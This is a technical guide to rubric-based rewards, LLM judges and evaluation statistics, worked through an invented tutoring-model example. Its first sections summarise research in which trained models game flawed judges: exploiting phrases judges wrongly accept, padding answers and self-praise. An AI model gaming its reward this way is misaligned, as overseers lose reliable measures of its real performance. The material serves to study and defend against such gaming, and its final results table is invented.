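### Which weakness a model exploits first

A flaw in the judge does no harm until the model writes something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first flaw a model would exploit by multiplying how often the model produced a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. If 5% of tutoring explanations contain a "same rule" sentence and the judge wrongly accepts 40% of those, the pattern earns a reward in 2% of explanations. A phrase that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of explanations earns a reward in 0.45% of them, so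 the model will probably exploit the "same rule" sentence first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned mathematics with a judge as its only source of reward. They first planted 14 empty patterns in the model, such as answering only "Thought process:". The model went on to exploit a pattern in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only 6. Without planting, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps, so the experiment is better evidence about which flaw a model exploits first than about how often models exploit flaws in ordinary training.

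The model exploited flaws only on problems it found hard. The training method, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt, so it reinforces a shortcut most strongly when honest attempts fail. If one response in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage (the weight it gets in the training update) is 2.47. If six earn it, each has an advantage of only 0.54. In the tutoring suite, the prompts that the model struggles with are therefore the first place to look for shortcuts.

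Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the reward flawed by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. They tracked the score without the bonus separately, and considered the gaming to have started once the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. On instruction-following prompts, the model was exploiting a bonus for specific words by step 116, one for a set format by step 301 and one for self-praise by step 478. The model took less time to exploit features that tended to appear in good answers.

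The bonus for specific words works much like a keyword check in a composite score. Training with it lowered the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7% to 27.3%, while training without a bonus raised it to 33.3%.

### How models gamed judged rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helped to establish training on rubrics. A judge scored every criterion, and the reward included no code checks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, a model trained with the best version of this method scored up to 31% higher (relative) than one trained on a judge's single overall rating. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the gain could reflect answers that suited this judge rather than better answers. A relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain that way.

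In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger judges check its responses. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three stronger judges rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

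Part of the rise could occur without gaming, because the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it inferred content the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted something only roughly on topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

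A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised errors or padding. The tutoring suite has a similar imbalance, since seven of its nine criteria reward including something.

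### Joining code and a judge in one reward

The mixed reward that Yu and colleagues designed tries to limit this kind of gaming. As well as tagging each criterion for a program or a judge, they mark it as essential or additional and give it a weight. The reward for a response is then

reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of the criterion scores

The content gate is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. The format gate is 0 if the response repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages, and a response over the length limit also gets 0.

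Before adding up the scores, the system spreads out those that are close together. A program that compares texts might give three responses 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, which hardly separates them. If all three are above a preset threshold, the system stretches them to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all are below it, they can't rise above 0.5, so the best of several failing responses never gets full credit.

Yu and colleagues trained a model that reads images on three sets of questions and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training. Training with the mixed reward raised this to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, which was 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points higher than training with a reward that only checked the final answer. Scores also stayed high for more of the training with the mixed reward.

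These comparisons show that adding criteria to a code check helped. They don't include a model trained on a judge alone, so the evidence that code makes the judge harder to fool comes from an audit of the scoring system. The system wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of responses written to attack it when it used code, and 21.2% when it didn't. For wrong but plausible responses, the rates were 5.6% and 7.1%. Even with code, attacks succeeded on 21.4% of the code-checked criteria, compared with 13.7% of the judged ones. The two sets of criteria differ, so these rates don't show that judges are safer, but a hybrid check can still be attacked through the model that extracts the value.

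### Is the mixture better than either part?

*VerIF* has the most direct comparison. Its reward is the average of a code score for requirements such as length and keywords and a judge's score for requirements such as style. Each score is 1 only if the response meets every requirement of that type. The same starting model, trained with different rewards, got these results on three instruction-following benchmarks:

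| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every requirement | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for style and content only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training on the mixture gave results two to three points better than training with a judge scoring every requirement. Training on code checks alone left the model worse on CFBench than before training, probably because about 78% of the training requirements needed a judge and so added nothing to the reward. But leaving the code-checked requirements out of the reward gave the best CFBench result, by one point. The reward rose fastest when only a judge scored the responses. *VerIF* suggests this may be because a judge is easier to game, but doesn't test the explanation.

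Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, averaged a program's result with the judge's score for each checklist item that a program could check. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses. One garbled "translation" passed a program's check for Spanish but got 0 from the judge, which shows that one measure can catch an error the other misses.

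In their results, the mixture did best from one starting model but not from another. When training started from a model that already followed instructions, the share of FollowBench prompts with every requirement met rose from 71.4% to 73.6% with programs alone, 73.8% with the judge alone and 75.3% with both. When it started from a model not yet trained to follow instructions, the judge alone did better than the mixture, at 55.3% against 51.7%. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes another study in which a mixture did best, but in that study, code scored the problems with fixed answers and rubrics scored the open-ended ones.

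A mixed reward usually trains a better model than either part alone. There is less evidence that it is also harder to game, and most of it comes from the audit by Yu and colleagues.

### Defences

One defence is to keep some criteria out of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned credit every time. It scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison between them fair.

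Without this defence, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science prompts fell 21.5 points from its peak, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training. Removing half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score with the defence was 7 points higher on science and 2 points higher on medicine. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

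Randomly removing criteria is a weaker defence when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing duplicates together worked better. The tutoring team could also keep a few criteria out of tuning and use them only to test the finished model.

A second, stronger judge can show when to stop training. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only every 20 steps because it cost about 20 times as much.

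However, a second judge can share the first one's biases. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for self-praise and another without a bonus. The model trained with the bonus was worse at following instructions but scored higher on Arena-Hard, a judge-scored benchmark (10.5 versus 8.5). Having the second judge score some responses without the rubric also helps, since Mahmoud and colleagues found the loss of conciseness that way.

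Criteria can also limit each other. A criterion that rewards coverage encourages long answers, so it needs a length limit alongside it. The limit alone isn't enough. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the maximum length, and many were mostly headings and placeholder lists. When Viswanathan and colleagues found their model writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer, they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material. They don't report testing that addition separately. Gunjal and colleagues did test criteria for common mistakes, and the model scored 37.2% with or without them. They suspect the criteria, written by a language model, were too vague. In the tutoring suite, a more specific criterion to pair with the 150-word limit would be "no sentence could be deleted without losing a step."

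Some weaknesses are easier to find before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad responses that passed every criterion and a second model repair the rubric, for up to seven rounds. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Blocking a single known trick is less reliable. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the model could still exploit another. In three of four runs, their product of rates predicted which pattern that would be.

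People should always label a fresh sample of explanations after tuning, because the judge's accuracy on the old ones may no longer apply. Suppose the judge is wrong about 80% of explanations with a "same rule" sentence and 5% of the rest. If 2% of explanations contain the sentence, the judge is wrong 6.5% of the time. If tuning raises that share to 60%, the unchanged judge is wrong half the time. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was gamed in all three runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was gamed in only one of three.

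## Reporting the results together

After tuning the tutoring model and labelling a fresh sample, the team has to report its results to people who saw none of the work. Published evaluations often leave out what these readers need. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that under a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once, and only about half to two-thirds reported any uncertainty.

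### What a reader needs

Each measure should have its own column (or row, if there are only a few models), with code checks, hybrid checks and judged criteria in separate groups. Each measure's false-pass and false-fail counts against human labels should appear beside it. A composite score should appear with its formula, including any gates.

The report should identify the exact versions of the checking code, the judge and the rubric, along with the judge's prompt and settings. Logging an identifier for every judge call also helps. Anand used these identifiers to discover that a service was returning saved copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeated calls. Without them, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

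Missing scores can be concentrated in a few prompts. In Zhu's test, the judge's output was unreadable for 30 of 210 answers. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions had no readable scores. The judge's measured error rate therefore covers only 13 questions.

When a judge cannot assess a criterion, the toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch can leave the case out, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. If a judge passes 60 explanations, fails 20 and cannot assess 20, the pass rate is 75% with those 20 left out, 70% with half credit and 60% if they count as failures. A report should state how many cases the judge could not assess and how they were handled.

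A report should include the hours people spent as well as the cost of judge calls. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared three research agents, Gemini 3 Flash was five to six times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and ranked the agents in the same order. But the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet, so a reader needs to know which judge produced the result.

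### Correcting a judged pass rate

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct its pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The judge passes most of the good responses and some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

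true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting a judge's pass rates for its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the tutoring judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 74% of one version's explanations and 60% of another's. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate, 0.20, from each pass rate and divides the result by 0.70, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The corrected rates are 0.54 / 0.70, or about 77%, and 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%. The gap grows from 14 points to 20 because the judge's errors had made the two versions look more alike.

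The correction also widens the interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If *o* is the observed rate among *n* responses, *t* is the corrected rate, and people labelled *g* good and *b* bad responses, then

standard error = √(*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*g* + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*b*) / (sens + spec − 1)

With 400 judged explanations and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the observed 74% has a 95% interval of 70% to 78%, and the corrected 77% has an interval of 68% to 86%. Judging more explanations would narrow the corrected interval only a little, since its margin would still be 7 points with an unlimited number.

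The gap between the versions grows from 14 ± 6 points to 20 ± 10. The uncertainty grows proportionally more than the gap, so the larger gap is no stronger evidence that the versions differ.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell similar models apart.

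### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when people have labelled only a few failures. The earlier judge's specificity had an interval of 15% to 85%, so an observed rate of 96% on a new set could correspond to a corrected rate anywhere from 85% to 98%, even with sensitivity held fixed.

The problem is more serious when the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose two tutoring versions both truly pass 60% of the time, but the newer one writes more "same rule" sentences, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge then passes 62% of the old version's explanations and 70% of the new one's. Correcting both results with the old version's error rates widens this false gap from 8 points to 11.

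Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The correction formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

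Fiedler therefore recommends reporting that number for each model and the difference between models, both with intervals. A small difference is only weakly reassuring. In mathematics the two models were almost tied, and the interval for the difference in judge quality included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### Prediction-powered inference

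Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the same model's responses, and then

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses − (judge's rate − people's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge passes 74% of all explanations. On a labelled sample, it passes 75% and teachers pass 78%, so the corrected rate is 74% plus the 3-point difference, or 77%. PPI++, a refined version of this correction, starts from the teachers' rate and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when they are poor predictors of the teachers' verdicts.

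Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the tutoring judge, with a true rate of 77%, 400 judged explanations and another 200 random ones that both the judge and teachers score:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
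|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 |
| Teachers' 200 labels alone | ±5.8 |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 |

Two of the corrections can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even with unlimited judged responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

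Rogan-Gladen has the advantage that its labelled set can contain a different share of good responses from the set being scored. Prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. If the labelled set had 100 good and 100 bad explanations, the tutoring judge would pass 55% of them and teachers would pass 50%. Prediction-powered inference would then lower the judge's pass rate on the scored set from 74% to 69%, when the true rate is 77%.

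To compare two tutoring versions, it is safer to label a random sample from each and use PPI++. This requires more labeling, since every new version needs its own labels. PPI++ also can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology case, it put the right model ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true gap of 4.8.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

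An interval is only useful if readers know which kinds of variation it includes.

| Source | Affects code | Affects a judge | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the evaluator drew | yes | yes | More prompts |
| The model's sampling | yes | yes | More responses per prompt |
| The judge's variation | no | yes | Repeats, or more judges |
| Which responses people labelled | yes, if an audit corrects the score | yes | More labels |

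People often rerun the judge when they should generate new responses. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much across new responses to the same prompts as across repeated judgments of the same response.

The variation across reruns of one judge also understates how much the choice of judge matters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten runs of one judge.

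Some of this variation cancels out in a comparison. A judge that is equally harsh on both versions lowers both scores, but one that prefers a version's style changes the gap, and more prompts don't help. Anand calculated the highest reliability that one judge can reach with unlimited prompts:

ceiling = *V* / (*V* + *D*)

*V* is the variance between models, and *D* is the variance from judges favouring different models. With six current judges, the ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8. The ceilings for the other three sets of prompts were above that standard. When the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, the ceiling was 0.986, although the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

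### Pairing and clustering

If both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator should analyse the difference on each prompt. A hard prompt lowers both scores, and subtraction removes this shared effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

standard error of the difference = √(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*)

*A* and *B* are the two standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between the versions' scores on the same prompts. If the versions pass 74% and 60% of 400 prompts and *r* is 0.5, pairing reduces the margin of error on the difference from 6.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

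Pairing can detect even smaller differences between models when scores are averaged over several responses per prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on a coding test of 164 questions for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged scores reduces it to between 2 and 4.

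Several responses to one prompt are not independent, however. If the scores for each prompt's four explanations correlate at 0.5, 400 explanations are only as informative as 160 independent ones. The simplest solution is to average the four scores for each prompt before calculating the interval. Related prompts need the same treatment. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after grouping the questions by passage.

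The usual formulas also become unreliable in small suites. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two versions.

### Weighting verdicts by their certainty

The composite score itself can also account for uncertainty. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (October 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues weight each verdict by how certain it seems. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings, at temperature zero, and take the majority verdict.

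The weight comes from conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with labelled ones. For about 2,000 labelled verdicts, they measure the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the correct label (1 or 0). For a new verdict, they measure the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the majority verdict. Then

weight = (1 + number of labelled distances at least as large) / (1 + number of labelled verdicts)

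If all six wordings agree, the distance is 0 and the weight is 1. If five agree, the distance is 1/6. If 399 of 1,999 labelled distances are at least that large, the weight is 0.2. The method then divides each weight by the total of the weights for the response.

Pan and colleagues tested this with three judges on five sets of response pairs. It picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did in all 15 combinations of judge and set, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which are common with equal weights and were scored as half correct. Other uncertainty weights also break ties but gained less, so tie-breaking probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

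The method guarantees that a correct verdict rarely gets a very low weight, provided the labelled cases resemble the new ones. A wrong verdict can still get full weight, as happens when a judge mistakenly accepts the "same rule" sentence in all six wordings.

The weights would also cause problems in a mixed composite. Code always returns the same verdict on a given response, so its six criteria in the tutoring suite (counting the hybrid check) would each keep a weight near 1. If the three judged criteria had weights of 0.2, their share of the score would fall from 33% to 9%, even though those criteria matter most for teaching. The tutoring team could instead leave the weights alone and report how often different wordings produce different verdicts.

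### When the judge changes

Companies retire models, so a suite that runs for years will eventually need a new judge. Rescoring the labelled set with the new judge gives its error rates and, as Fiedler notes, needs no new human labels. The team should save every response so that the new judge can rescore any earlier version that still matters for comparison. The code scores stay valid as long as the code hasn't changed.

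In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

They propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples:

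- If the new judge gives most examples the same score, don't use it.
- If the order changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level has moved, adjust the scale.

The thresholds were chosen after some of the data had been seen. A small audit can also underestimate how many pass decisions change when one model replaces another. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% changed in the audit but 33% changed in a larger set. Adjusting the scale reduced the 33% to 19%.

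Sometimes a judge changes without notice, and the judged score falls for no obvious reason. The code scores can help to find the cause, since a change in the judge cannot affect them. A fixed set of human-labelled explanations is a more direct test, because a change in the tutoring model cannot affect the judge's scores on it. If the judged pass rate drops by ten points, the likely causes are:

| Code scores | Judge's scores on the fixed set | Likely cause |
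|---|---|---|
| Same | Lower | The judge became stricter |
| Changed | Same | The tutoring model changed |
| Same | Same | The model teaches worse in a way the code can't detect |
| Changed | Lower | Both changed |

Hybrid checks are less useful here because the model that extracts the text can change too.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the fixed-set method on a stream of responses. The method detected a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new score, but this gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so Li used a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

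### Results for two versions of the tutoring model

In this invented example, the old and new versions each wrote four explanations for each of the same 100 prompts. Two teachers labelled one randomly chosen explanation per prompt from each version, without knowing which version wrote it. The corrected rates use basic prediction-powered inference, and the intervals come from resampling whole prompts.

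| Measure | Scored by | As scored: old, new | Corrected: old, new | Difference in points (95% interval) | Bad ones passed: old, new | Good ones failed: old, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | code | 98%, 91% | – | −7 (−11 to −3) | 0 of 2, 0 of 9 | 0 of 98, 0 of 91 |
| Uses the required words | code | 81%, 96% | – | +15 (+9 to +21) | 0 of 18, 0 of 4 | 1 of 82, 0 of 96 |
| Ends with a question mark | code | 97%, 99% | – | +2 (−1 to +5) | 0 of 3, 0 of 1 | 0 of 97, 0 of 99 |
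| Worked examples are correct | hybrid check | 97%, 97% | – | 0 (−3 to +3) | 1 of 3, 0 of 3 | 1 of 97, 1 of 97 |
| Gives a reason that covers every case | judge | 60%, 74% | 58%, 63% | +5 (−8 to +18) | 9 of 43, 16 of 36 | 7 of 57, 5 of 64 |
| Explains terms a beginner may not know | judge | 70%, 72% | 66%, 69% | +3 (−8 to +14) | 7 of 34, 7 of 31 | 3 of 66, 4 of 69 |
| Closing question makes the student use the explanation | judge | 62%, 63% | 57%, 50% | −7 (−20 to +6) | 9 of 43, 17 of 50 | 4 of 57, 4 of 50 |
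| Composite, from 0 to 100 | all but the keyword and question-mark checks | 61, 62 | 57, 54 | −3 (−11 to +5) | – | – |

- **Composite formula:** 0 if the explanation exceeds 150 words or contains a wrong example, and otherwise the percentage of the three judged criteria that it passes.
- **Versions:** checking code 1.4, rubric 3, and one judge at temperature zero, using the release of November 1, 2026.
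- **Missing verdicts:** nine of 2,400, counted as failures. Leaving them out changes no rate by more than half a point.
- **Cost:** about $6 for model calls and 13 hours of teachers' time.

The new version uses the required words more often but also exceeds the word limit more often. The judge's pass rate for giving a general reason was 14 points higher for the new version, but the judge also wrongly passed a larger share of its bad explanations (16 of 36, compared with 9 of 43 for the old version). Correcting for the judge's errors reduces the gain to 5 points, with an interval that includes both 0 and 14. Applying the old version's error rates to both versions would have given a gain of 21 points. These results don't show whether the new version teaches better or worse on prompts like these, and they come from only one judge. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times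 as many prompts and labels. If the screen cuts off text after 150 words, the team should fix the length problem first, because 9% of the new explanations would lose their endings.
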